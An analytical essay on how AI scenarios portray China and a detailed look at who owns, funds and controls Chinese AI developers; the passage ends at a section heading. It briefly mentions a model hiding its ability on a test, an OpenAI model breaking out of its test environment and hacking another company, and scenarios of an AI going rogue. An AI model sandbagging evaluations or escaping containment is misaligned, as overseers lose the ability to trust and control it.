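Plan A's most detailed work is on the possibility that Beijing cheats. It imagines the Party building a secret AI project under a hydroelectric power station, and calculates how much electricity the project would need, how smuggled chips would get there and how fast its research would go. This is the only Party-run AI project in Plan A's account of China, and its purpose is to break the agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that a project with the untraced 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This is one reason Plan A lasts about a decade rather than fifty years.

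Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that chip smuggling could leave even the Chinese government unsure where its country's chips are. If both sides wanted a deal, Beijing might honestly say that it could not account for some chips, and Washington would suspect a secret project. The deal could then fail even if neither government intended to cheat. He said it matters more that Beijing can find China's chips than that Washington can. He favors either enforcing the American export controls properly or repealing them, because badly enforced controls encourage smuggling.

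His example shows how weak enforcement can ruin even a sincere commitment, because a government that cannot find its companies' chips cannot prove that it is keeping its word. The problem hardly comes up in AI 2027, since DeepCent's project already has most of the chips.

*Local detours on a narrow path*, a 2025 scenario, describes a treaty failing inside China. Beijing signs, and its regulators follow the rules at first. Then AI labs and local officials jointly pressure them. The regulators let a lab underreport a training run, and later they accept a test in which a model has hidden some of its ability. The concessions add up until a frontier lab is working towards superintelligence and its regulator either doesn't know or is helping.

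The scenario is short and cites no Chinese case for these steps, so it is better evidence that they could happen than that they are likely to. Plan A's public logs would make an underreported training run hard to hide. They would help less with a model that deliberately does badly on a test, and not at all with chips that a local official had kept off the register.

### Would Beijing want the deal?

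Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders would probably refuse today. In his view, they do not take loss of control very seriously, and they expect their position to improve with time. He thinks they might change their minds if they came to fear AI itself, perhaps after more incidents like the one in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company. They might also do so if they concluded that America's compute advantage would keep them behind until superintelligence arrives. Plan A relies heavily on this second possibility. It gives the United States a significant lead in 2029 and describes China as a country in which power would not concentrate by default.

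*Is it Actually a Deal?* disputes this. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and lists industries where China leads, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and older types of chip. It argues that a confident country would not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history over a gap that might close. The author who replied conceded that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, but pointed out that the United States would then have more reason to want one.

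The two governments might also want incompatible deals. thezvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports the view of a commentator called Yishan that Beijing might accept equality in AI but never a treaty that fixed American superiority. Plan A does let Chinese companies catch up, by giving them American methods and a decade to use them. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject, and that Beijing would see a deal without them as containment. thezvi agrees that common ground will be hard to find, but answers that many agreements looked impossible until a crisis made them urgent, and that both countries would have much to gain.

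The AI Futures Project's war games give this answer some support. Kokotajlo says his team has run about 100 of them with various players. In a good number, though not most, the United States and China agree to a drastic shutdown, such as unplugging their datacenters until they understand what is going on. Usually they do so too late, after a superintelligent AI has gone rogue. The games suggest that people playing governments will cooperate when they are frightened enough. They are weaker evidence about enforcement, because a player who speaks for a whole country can switch off its datacenters without persuading any companies.

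Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. Beijing could then see how the United States had acted before promising anything itself. He believes that slowing American research would slow China too, because Chinese developers copy so many American ideas and use distillation. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that he regretted having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal with China.

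### The scenarios compared

A dash means that a scenario's account of China gives no answer.

| Scenario | Who owns the Chinese developers | Who directs the chips | Who decides for China | China's part in an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | The state nationalizes AI research under DeepCent's leadership | DeepCent's project, mostly at one site | The General Secretary | Asks for a deal repeatedly; signs a treaty that two AIs have designed |
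| Situational Awareness | — | The Party, through a national building effort | The Party | Accepts American terms once it cannot win |
| *Local detours on a narrow path* | Labs with official backing | — | Regulators, under pressure from labs and local officials | Signs, then fails to enforce |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Existing companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, stay separate | The companies, in licensed datacenters with foreign auditors | Regulators, then Xi Jinping | Founding partner; polices its own companies and inspects American ones |

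Plan A resembles the real industry most closely, but it barely addresses ownership. Its deal works through chips and datacenters, so it doesn't matter whether the state, a founder or a foreign fund holds Alibaba's shares. That is a strength if the monitoring works. If some chips escape monitoring, Beijing would have to rely on its ordinary influence over the companies, and then it would matter who owns and controls them.

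### Why authors write a single Chinese actor

Even Plan A simplifies its plot for convenience. It has many companies, but it begins with two governments and adds the others later, and Kokotajlo admits that it "handwaves" over how much power each country would get. This simplification leaves out disagreements inside a country. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A treats complicated human institutions as a "point mass", the physicist's term for an object with no internal parts. Kokotajlo's defence is that a detailed story exposes mistakes which a general proposal would hide. He calls this scenario scrutiny and compares it to military war games. This is a good reason to write scenarios, but the method only exposes mistakes in the parts that are written out in detail.

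Nuclear arms control also encourages writers to think in terms of governments. The United States and the Soviet Union owned their warheads, so a promise by either government covered nearly everything that mattered, whereas most of the leading AI models belong to companies. Kokotajlo qualifies the analogy, pointing out that AI is far more dangerous to its owner than a nuclear weapon and far more useful in a domestic power struggle. He prefers to compare Plan A with the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who did not trust each other were in constant contact over practical details. But that comparison also involves two governments that controlled the forces they were committing.

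The belief that small differences in compute could decide the race gives China a reason to merge its companies. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast. By that rule, a dozen equal companies that pooled their chips would do research a little over three times as fast as any one of them. If the American lead is only about six months, that could be enough to put China ahead. The calculation assumes that pooling has no drawbacks and that the companies were not already learning from each other. Chinese developers already get some of the benefits of a merger by publishing many of their models.

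American proposals for a national AI project make a Chinese one seem natural. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project was a single secret effort under military command. The Commission's looser version would have given leading AI, cloud and datacenter companies long-term government contracts and put their supplies under the highest defence priority. It did not propose merging the companies. The recommendation is evidence of what some Americans wanted their own government to do, not that China had or was planning such a project. One could argue that Beijing would probably copy an American programme, but that prediction depends on Washington moving first.

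Authors also write for officials who already think in terms of a race with China. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique Plan A before publication, argues that this framing strengthens a harmful story and that domestic concerns may shape AI policy more. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he uses the framing because "that's where D.C. is at", and that he wants to show policymakers a way out of the race. He added that Ngo may be right. thezvi dislikes the framing too, but expects most readers to dismiss a scenario without it as unrealistic.

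## Checking who owns and funds the Chinese developers

In AI 2027, the state nationalizes China's AI research, but the story doesn't say who owned it. In reality, most of the leading developers are owned by a mix of founders, larger technology companies and investment funds, and some of those funds contain state money. Ownership matters for judging the scenario because it determines who would lose from a merger and whether Beijing could direct a developer just by voting its shares.

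### Three measures of a stake

A registered shareholding is the percentage beside a name on a company's official list of shareholders. That name is often a fund or a partnership. Look-through ownership traces the shareholding to the people or public bodies behind it, multiplying the percentages at each step. If a city government owns 40% of a fund and the fund owns 10% of a developer, the city has a look-through stake of 4%, although it is not on the developer's register.

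Voting control is the power to decide matters at shareholder meetings, and it can differ widely from both percentages. Some companies give their founders shares with several votes each. Others put investors into a limited partnership, where a general partner makes the decisions and can cast all of the partnership's votes, even if it contributed almost none of the money. The other partners only share in the profits.

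WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) applies these measures to five Chinese start-ups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Its figures are the best starting point, and other records confirm several of them. However, WireScreen sells ownership data, so it benefits when tracing finds something the public register does not show. The figures date from August 6, 2026, and DeepSeek's were out of date by November.

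### Moonshot, traced step by step

Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen registered shareholders, none of which is a government body. The founder, Yang Zhilin, owns 51.8%, a growth fund owns 11.8% and a technology-innovation fund owns 4.0%. Tencent has a stake through an investment vehicle, and the other nine shareholders are individuals and partnerships.

WireScreen looked up the owners of each shareholder, then the owners of those owners, and continued until it reached people or public bodies. It found more than thirty final owners, of which eighteen were government bodies:

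| Government body | Look-through stake in Moonshot's Beijing company |
|---|---|
| National Council for Social Security Fund (the national pension reserve) | 7.4% |
| Shenzhen's finance bureau | 2.7% |
| The State Council's state asset office | 1.3% |
| Yangzhou's city government | 1.0% |
| Shanghai's state asset office | 0.8% |
| Thirteen other provincial, city and district bodies | 0.1% to 0.6% each, about 4.9% together |
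| Total | 18.1% |

The total depends on which investors count as part of the state. The pension reserve accounts for two-fifths of it, and a pension fund normally invests for returns, not to steer a company's research. But WireScreen leaves out the 4.5% it traces to state enterprises, the 3.6% it traces to guidance funds (government-backed funds that invest through professional managers) and the 1.8% that belongs to state-linked insurers. It warns against adding its categories together.

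The eighteen bodies would also struggle to act as one shareholder. They answer to different levels of government, and each invests in Moonshot through at least one fund, so a fund manager normally casts the vote. Yang alone holds a majority of the Beijing company. The tracing therefore shows that public bodies have a real interest in Moonshot's success, but not that any official can tell the company what to do.

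WireScreen computed the 18.1% figure from many separate filings, so no single document contains it. Moonshot is reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong. If it does, its prospectus would be a good way to check the figure.

### The holding company abroad

Most of these start-ups began with a holding company abroad and an operating company in China. The holding company is usually in the Cayman Islands, with a Hong Kong company beneath it. Founders and foreign venture funds own shares in the holding company, which is normally the one that goes public. The Chinese operating company has the licences and employs the staff. China restricts foreign ownership of many internet businesses, so the holding company often controls the operating company by contract instead of owning it outright.

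Chinese records cover only the operating company, where domestic investors, including government bodies, hold their shares. The percentages for Moonshot describe its Beijing company, not the whole group. Press reports have put Alibaba's stake in Moonshot between the mid-teens and 36%, which the company has not confirmed. If 36% were right and the Beijing percentages applied to the whole group, Alibaba, Yang and the eighteen government bodies would together own about 106% of it, so at least one of the three must have a share of the group smaller than these figures.

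Some companies are now dismantling this arrangement, which WireScreen attributes to pressure from Chinese regulators on holding structures abroad. StepFun removed its upper layer in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same before it goes public. Zhipu went public as a company incorporated in China, while MiniMax has kept its foreign parent.

Offshore companies also have less foreign money to raise. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, dollar funds fell from nearly 14% of Chinese venture fundraising in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025. Chinese state funds can buy shares in the operating company directly.

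Dismantling an offshore structure makes ownership easier to check because all the shareholders then appear on one public register. It can also sharply change a shareholder's recorded percentage without anyone selling shares. The 99% that WireScreen gives for StepFun under holding and control comes from a register dated before the April conversion, when investors' stakes abroad would not have appeared on it. It is therefore not a reliable measure of the founder's power today.

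### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek took no outside money in its first three years, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) gives two reasons he later sought outside investment. Larger companies were hiring away his researchers, whose share options had no market price, and DeepSeek wanted to build its own datacenters. An investment round would value the options and pay for some of the datacenters' chips.

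In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan (more than $7 billion). Liang put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a central government fund, put in about 1 billion.

*DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) describes unusual terms for DeepSeek's funding round, based on an account by people who knew the deal. The commercial investors invested through a partnership that Liang manages, got no votes in DeepSeek and agreed not to sell for five years. The national AI fund bought its 0.28% stake directly and was exempt from the five-year restriction. It also received votes, which made the state the only outside investor with a vote.

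DeepSeek's second funding round, in the autumn, raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion). The Information reported the details in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and 智东西 summarized them for Chinese readers in *DeepSeek千亿融资名单曝光* (2026). State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and CITIC Securities, supplied 27% of this round, up from 2% of the June round. Across both rounds, state investors supplied about 19% of the money and technology companies about 42%.

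DeepSeek has not published the terms, but the change is visible in the company register. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists the shareholders after November 17:

| Registered shareholder | Stake |
|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership for the second round | 17.27% |
| Hangzhou Chengli, the partnership for the first round | 7.04% |
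| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% |

WireScreen's earlier numbers can be checked against these entries. The national AI fund bought some of the new shares in November, and subtracting them leaves it with 0.28% of the old total, as WireScreen had reported. WireScreen put Liang's stake at 81.6%, which the new shares would have diluted to about 67.4%. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) gives 67.42%. The match is good evidence that WireScreen calculated the stakes correctly, although both calculations probably start from the same public filings.

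动察Beating put Liang's stake at more than 75%. The difference may come from counting all of Ningbo Cheng'en's shares as his, since the partnership's shares and his personal shares add up to 75.3%.

Liang's voting power is greater than any of these figures. He owns 99% of the company that acts as general partner of both investor partnerships, so he controls their votes as well as his own. Together, these come to 49.9% before counting Ningbo Cheng'en, where most of the economic interest must also be his. The investors in the second partnership have no votes in DeepSeek either, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026).

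A headline about 27% state money can easily mislead, because it refers to the cash in one round, which bought only about 17% of DeepSeek. The state's stake in the register is 0.39%, but state investors also hold a share through the second partnership, which owns 17.27% of the company. According to the breakdown by 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, China Mobile and CITIC Securities each contributed 7.65% of the partnership's capital, a fund linked to China Life 4.78%, and China Telecom 2.87%. Together that is 23% of the partnership, or about 4% of DeepSeek. Adding the national AI fund and some smaller state investors brings the total to between 4% and 5%.

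This estimate is rough because several of these state companies have private shareholders, which would lower it, and some of the private funds probably contain state money, which would raise it.

DeepSeek also chose its investors, which would have been difficult for a company that depended on state money. 动察Beating reports that a state-backed fund offered 3 billion yuan through an intermediary, was given a company email address and then heard nothing. 杨 reports that another state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to join the partnership. DeepSeek generally refused to negotiate with investors who asked for better terms.

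### Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun

Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University's computer science department and listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026. Eight shareholders who have agreed to act together control 30.2% of it. Government bodies own 4.9%, and Tsinghua, a public university, owns another 3.5%. These figures come from the listing prospectus, for which the company is legally responsible, so they are more reliable than WireScreen's calculations for Moonshot. Zhipu's visible state share is smaller than the one WireScreen found by tracing Moonshot's ownership.

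MiniMax listed a day later. Its founder and chief executive, Yan Junjie, gets his power from shares with extra votes. He had 72.1% of the votes at the time of the listing, and his investment vehicles owned 22.7% of the shares after a share sale in July 2026. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%.

StepFun has the clearest local government backing of the five. Shanghai state investment vehicles, the insurer China Life and Pudong Venture Capital joined its January 2026 funding round. Nobody can reliably calculate their percentage stakes until the company's new register is complete.

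Tencent has invested in all five start-ups, so it gains something whichever one does best. Alibaba has invested in three. Both companies also train competing models of their own. A merger like the one in AI 2027 would have to compensate or override these investors as well as the founders.

### The platforms and Huawei

The large platforms grew with foreign capital. Wang names IDG and Goldman Sachs among the firms that funded the first wave of Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong and Tencent's in Hong Kong, so pension funds and small investors around the world own parts of both. Prosus, a Dutch-listed company controlled by the South African group Naspers, has long been Tencent's largest shareholder and owns a little under a quarter of its shares. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers can nominate most of the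 board, so control is again separate from share ownership.

ByteDance is private. During the American dispute over TikTok, it said that global investors owned about 60% of the company and that its founder and employees owned the rest. A state-backed firm also owns 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary, a stake that matters because of the rights attached to it.

Huawei says its employees wholly own it through a trade union committee. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds less than 1%. The scholars Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that the employees have a contractual right to a share of profits but do not own the company. In their view, the union committee may make Huawei effectively state-owned, because Chinese trade unions answer to the Party. Huawei rejects this. Resolving the dispute requires knowing how the committee works in practice, which can't be learned from a list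 of shareholders.

Nationalizing these companies, unlike taking over a state enterprise, would take property from Chinese founders and employees, and also from foreign investors at Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

### More than 6,000 filings

Share registers cover a dozen companies at most. A much broader source is Qian, in *China’s AI Landscape*, who examined more than 6,000 records from the registry behind China's filing regime for public-facing AI, with data up to November 2025. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, used two sets of records:

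- One covers generative AI models and services. It includes models that a company trained or fine-tuned itself, as well as products that run another developer's model.
- The other covers individual functions that generate text, images, video or sound. Qian used it to see what the leading developers were trying to sell.

Private companies have made most of the filings in development and deployment since 2023. They include Alibaba, the tutoring company TAL and Tesla. State participants have become more active but are well behind. China Mobile had three models in the registry, China Telecom five and the IT group Inspur seven.

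Many of the state models are for narrow uses. Engineers at Tongji University built CivilGPT for civil engineering, and an official information centre in Guangxi built a legal model for dealings with Southeast Asia. Public hospitals had launched five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had launched seven customer service assistants. Shanghai AI Lab is one of the few state-backed bodies in the registry that build general-purpose models.

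The private developers also differed in what they built. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on large general-purpose models. Alibaba filed tools for shopping and offices, Tencent focused more on entertainment, and all four of the big internet companies offered virtual human presenters. One would expect this from companies looking for customers. In AI 2027's merged effort, by contrast, each company's datacenter runs part of a single research programme.

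However, the registry would not reveal a secret project. It excludes military work, unreleased research, internal company systems and operations abroad. If Beijing moved a hundred researchers to a guarded site to train a model the public would never use, the filings would not change. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that the state runs the visible industry, but it provides almost no evidence about a hidden laboratory.

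The counts have other limitations. A developer's later models usually appear under its original entry, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one record. A hospital's chatbot counts as much as DeepSeek. Approval takes two to five months, so the dates are late. A tally by type of company would put Moonshot among the private developers, regardless of what tracing its funds might show.

Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80% of China's AI development and deployment, and the top three for over 60%. Many of the country's best universities and richest cities are in these places, but local governments have also been paying for filings.

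### How state money reaches a developer

Guidance funds are the largest channel. Wang puts their committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) at the end of 2024. This is what 2,178 funds had registered, not what they had paid out, and it includes infrastructure partnerships. Between 2000 and 2023, nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital went to AI-related firms, a category much wider than model developers.

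The money usually passes through several intermediaries. In the 100-billion-yuan national venture capital fund that began in 2025, a national company finances regional funds, which finance smaller funds, typically run by private managers who choose the start-ups. Chains like this help explain how the city government of Yangzhou could come to own 1% of a Beijing developer that it may never have dealt with directly.

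The National AI Industry Investment Fund owns the voting stake in DeepSeek. Two ministries set up the fund in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, days after the United States tightened its chip export controls. It can invest across the whole AI supply chain, from computing power and data to robots and self-driving cars. The fund is too small to be the main financier of China's leading developers, since DeepSeek raised almost twice the fund's capital in a single round.

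State investors can have influence without votes. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain a redemption clause, which forces the company to buy back an investor's shares if it misses a target such as a date for going public. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable, and founders who cannot pay may be put on a national debtor blacklist. A state fund with such a clause could put severe pressure on a struggling founder. DeepSeek's first-round investors are in nearly the opposite position because they agreed to a five-year lock-up.

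Local governments also give money without taking shares. Dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan when a company gets a model through the registry. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for a foundation model trained on more than 10 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. MiniMax reported spending roughly $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model. Qian compares the usual rewards with that figure and concludes that they are large enough to affect where companies locate.

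That is plausible for a small company but much less so for DeepSeek, whose second round was over 2,000 times as large as Hangzhou's top award. The rewards also make the number of filings weaker evidence of progress, because some companies may file a model mainly to collect the money.

Compute vouchers cover part of a company's bill for renting chips in a datacenter. The national planning agency encouraged them in December 2023, and local governments set the terms. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, the vouchers usually cover 30% to 60% of the cost and are typically worth $140,000 to $200,000.

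### Provinces bid against each other

Chinese cities compete for AI companies by offering subsidies. Hangzhou has offered individual vouchers worth up to $1.1 million. Shanghai has offered to cover 80% of training fees, while Shenzhen covers up to 60% for start-ups and 50% for established companies. Beijing's city government pays 40% of the cost of Chinese-made compute and 30% of the cost of foreign compute, which also promotes domestic chips. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for a filed model from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025.

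The central government causes some of this bidding. According to American Affairs, provinces usually have to commit their own money to get access to national funds, and officials who have done so need results to show for it. Wang writes that officials change posts every three to five years, so they prefer investments that look successful before they leave. They often require a company to bring money back to the local economy, for example by opening an operation there, even if spending the money elsewhere would help its research more.

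This produces a lot of duplication. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023. More than 500 datacenter projects followed in 2023 and 2024, and many facilities have stood idle or run at 20% to 30% of capacity. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that local officials kept choosing AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?"

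His complaint could support either side of an argument about consolidation. It shows that the top leader sees the waste and might want fewer projects, but also that provinces kept copying each other until he objected in public. Wang finds that the wider campaign against excessive competition has achieved little so far. AI 2027 moves the country's best researchers to the Tianwan plant in Jiangsu, which officials in Hangzhou would have reason to resist because they can count DeepSeek and Alibaba as local successes.

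### State-driven or private-led?

State money has become much more important to Chinese start-ups. Deals involving foreign investors accounted for 54.8% of Chinese venture capital in 2018 but only about 20% in 2023. New rules also cut off much of the private domestic money. By 2024, state-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions to venture funds. Wang argues that the terms of this funding now have a disproportionate influence on what companies build.

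Guo and Xu (2026) go further in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, writing that the Party commands even private firms and directs capital into state projects. They present DeepSeek as an isolated success of the kind such mobilization can produce, like the Soviet Sputnik. This account fits DeepSeek's history poorly, because Liang's hedge fund paid for the work that led to R1, and the national AI fund invested about seventeen months after the model came out. Guo and Xu could reply that the Party does not need shares to command a company. That may be true, but it is a claim about political control, which the funding record cannot prove.

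Qian reads the filings as evidence of a private-led industry in which local governments compete and state bodies fill gaps. Much of this is compatible with Wang's account, because Qian counts products and their makers while Wang tracks funding. A private company financed by a state-backed fund fits both descriptions. The 82% figure also covers venture funds in every industry, in a year when total fundraising was the lowest in almost a decade. The leading AI developers have received their largest sums from other sources, including Tencent, Alibaba and Liang himself.

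If state money were driving the frontier, it should tend to arrive before a company's important results. WireScreen found that none of the five start-ups began as a state-owned company and that state capital came later. This favours the private-led reading of how these developers began, but leaves open who will pay for their next, much more expensive models. The rise from 2% to 27% in DeepSeek's two rounds suggests that state money may be becoming more important.

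It would also help to know which companies could have raised the same money without the state. DeepSeek almost certainly could have raised most of it, since it was turning investors away. It is less clear whether StepFun could have. If private investors would not have funded its January round without Shanghai's participation, city officials have real influence over whether the company survives. Records of which investors committed first, and on what conditions, would be more informative than the final percentages.

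A state fund has much more power if its contract lets it veto a merger, appoint a director or demand its money back than if it only shares in the profits. Wang notes that some guidance fund managers insist on approving the investments of the private funds they finance, or choose the companies themselves. This is evidence that they influence who gets money, but showing that state investors influence research would require cases in which a developer changed its chips, release plans or choice of models after a state investor asked it to.

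DeepSeek may soon provide some of this evidence. It is reportedly preparing to list in Shanghai, and could apply as early as the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027. Its prospectus would have to describe shareholders' rights and any government subsidies. If the prospectus shows that the national AI fund has no voting power beyond its 0.39%, Beijing could not outvote Liang, and any power to make DeepSeek stop a training run would have to come from outside the share structure.

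## Checking how the Party and state control companies they do not own

Chinese officials have many ways to control a company they do not own. They can stop it from launching a product, listing on a stock exchange, taking foreign money or selling itself to a foreign buyer, and they can stop its staff from leaving the country. They can also steer it through the Party members on its staff, a small stake with special rights, or advice about which chips to buy. The merger in AI 2027 would go further, because officials would have to order rival developers to hand over their models, researchers and chips.

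### The filing regime

The Cyberspace Administration adapted the filing regime from a 2022 regime for recommendation algorithms. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the agency's staff learned from the older regime what information was useful to ask for and which interventions were technically feasible. In April 2023 the agency published draft rules for generative AI that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Scholars published proposals for softer wording, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final rules, issued that July, were milder. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, calls them "a de-facto licensing regime" because a public chatbot and the model underneath it must pass a review.

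A filing goes through four steps:

1. The developer tests its own model or hires someone to do it. The official technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of them about content. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse.
2. The developer sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration's office in its province, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and the test questions.
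3. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the model, then pass the application to the national office for a final decision.
4. The regulator adds the approved model to a public list. A company that only builds a product on someone else's approved model can use a shorter provincial registration.

Qian found that approval takes two to five months, and the first companies waited about as long. Baidu opened an invitation-only version of Ernie Bot in March 2023, and the regulator cleared it for general release in August, along with ten other models.

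The regulator can therefore keep any chatbot from the Chinese public for months, but its review starts only when a company wants to launch a product. A developer could train a model of any size and use it privately to speed up its own research without filing anything. In AI 2027, this private use drives the race, since OpenBrain's best models do most of their important work before the public sees them.

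In the review, the agency's specialist teams have mainly audited how companies' models answer politically sensitive questions. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials may have relaxed a little even about this, because a chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions.

### Ant and Alibaba

The best-known example of Chinese officials blocking a private company is Ant Group's stock market listing in 2020. Ant, a payments company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the world's largest listing. On October 24, Ma criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Regulators summoned him on November 2, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

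The action against Alibaba was slower. The market regulator opened an antitrust investigation in December 2020 and fined the company $2.8 billion the following April for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. The fine equalled 4% of Alibaba's domestic sales in 2019. Ant had to reorganize itself under the central bank's supervision, and Ma gave up control of it in January 2023.

Officials vetoed Ant's share sale and also changed how the company was organized and who controlled it. However, these changes took over two years, and officials were applying existing banking and competition rules. Neither case involved telling engineers what to build.

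The pressure did not last. In February 2025 Xi Jinping held a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, and Ma was among the guests.

### American money and the Manus order

In spring 2026, officials used similar powers to limit American involvement in Chinese AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planner) and other agencies had told several private companies, including Moonshot, to reject American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. Reuters, summarizing the same Bloomberg report, also named StepFun. It later corrected its account of ByteDance to say that regulators had "decided on" similar restrictions for the company, which does not mean they had told it.

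The evidence for this instruction comes from unnamed people rather than a published rule, so a foreign government cannot look up whether it is still in force. That makes the instruction hard to use in an international agreement.

The instruction affected who funds research more than what researchers work on. Moonshot could still decide what to train, but it had fewer possible investors, which gave domestic funds, including state-backed ones, somewhat more bargaining power. The effect on most start-ups was probably modest, because dollar funds had already shrunk to about 1% of Chinese venture fundraising.

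Chinese officials objected to Meta's purchase of Manus after the deal had gone through. Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it laid off staff in China and rebranded itself as a Singapore company. Meta bought the company that December for $2 billion.

Beijing's response took several months:

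- In March 2026, the authorities barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.
- On April 27, the state planner's office for reviewing foreign investment cancelled the deal. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) described the order as a one-line notice that cited laws and regulations without elaborating.
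- On August 11, Manus told users that it would delete some of the data created since Meta's purchase, as *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported.
- By September 3, Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

Beijing made one of America's largest companies give up a business that had moved its headquarters out of China, which is strong evidence that Beijing can block a deal. The founders' presence in China probably mattered more than where the company was registered.

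But the order came four months after the purchase, and Meta took over three more months to comply. Undoing a purchase does not erase what the buyer's engineers have learned in the meantime. An order to stop a training run would have the same weakness if it came after the model was finished.

Manus also went back to its founders. Beijing did not publicly assign it to Alibaba or a state laboratory, which one might expect of a government gathering its AI companies into one project.

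In 2026 the planner, like the internet regulator, was restricting companies, at least where foreigners were involved, so it is clearly willing to burden them for the sake of national security. This complicates the usual picture of Chinese AI policy, in which the regulator restricts companies and the planner protects growth.

### Staff who need permission to travel

China has long controlled the foreign travel of academics, public employees and executives at state-owned enterprises, according to Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026). Officials have recently begun applying such controls to private AI companies.

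DeepSeek seems to have been an early case. In March 2025 The Information reported that some of its employees had given up their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. The Carnegie Endowment adds that authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff.

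By May 2026, the travel controls had spread to private companies. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) summarized the September report for Taiwanese readers, noting that the policy is not a complete travel ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone under restrictions.

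The State Council has also put part of this power into published rules. Since September 15, 2026, people who break technology import and export regulations can be banned from leaving China. People who commit offences abroad can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the terms are vague and that outsiders will learn what they mean only from actual cases.

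Travel controls are quick to use and hard for a company to resist because they apply to individuals. They could help enforce an agreement by keeping founders from moving abroad to continue forbidden research. But they could also lead some of the best specialists to leave before they are important enough for the state to stop them. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports Bloomberg's conclusion that ambitious specialists may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving.

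In AI 2027, China's researchers move into guarded housing next to a nuclear plant. Needing permission for a foreign holiday is a much milder restriction, and it doesn't change who each researcher works for.

### Controls on models leaving the country

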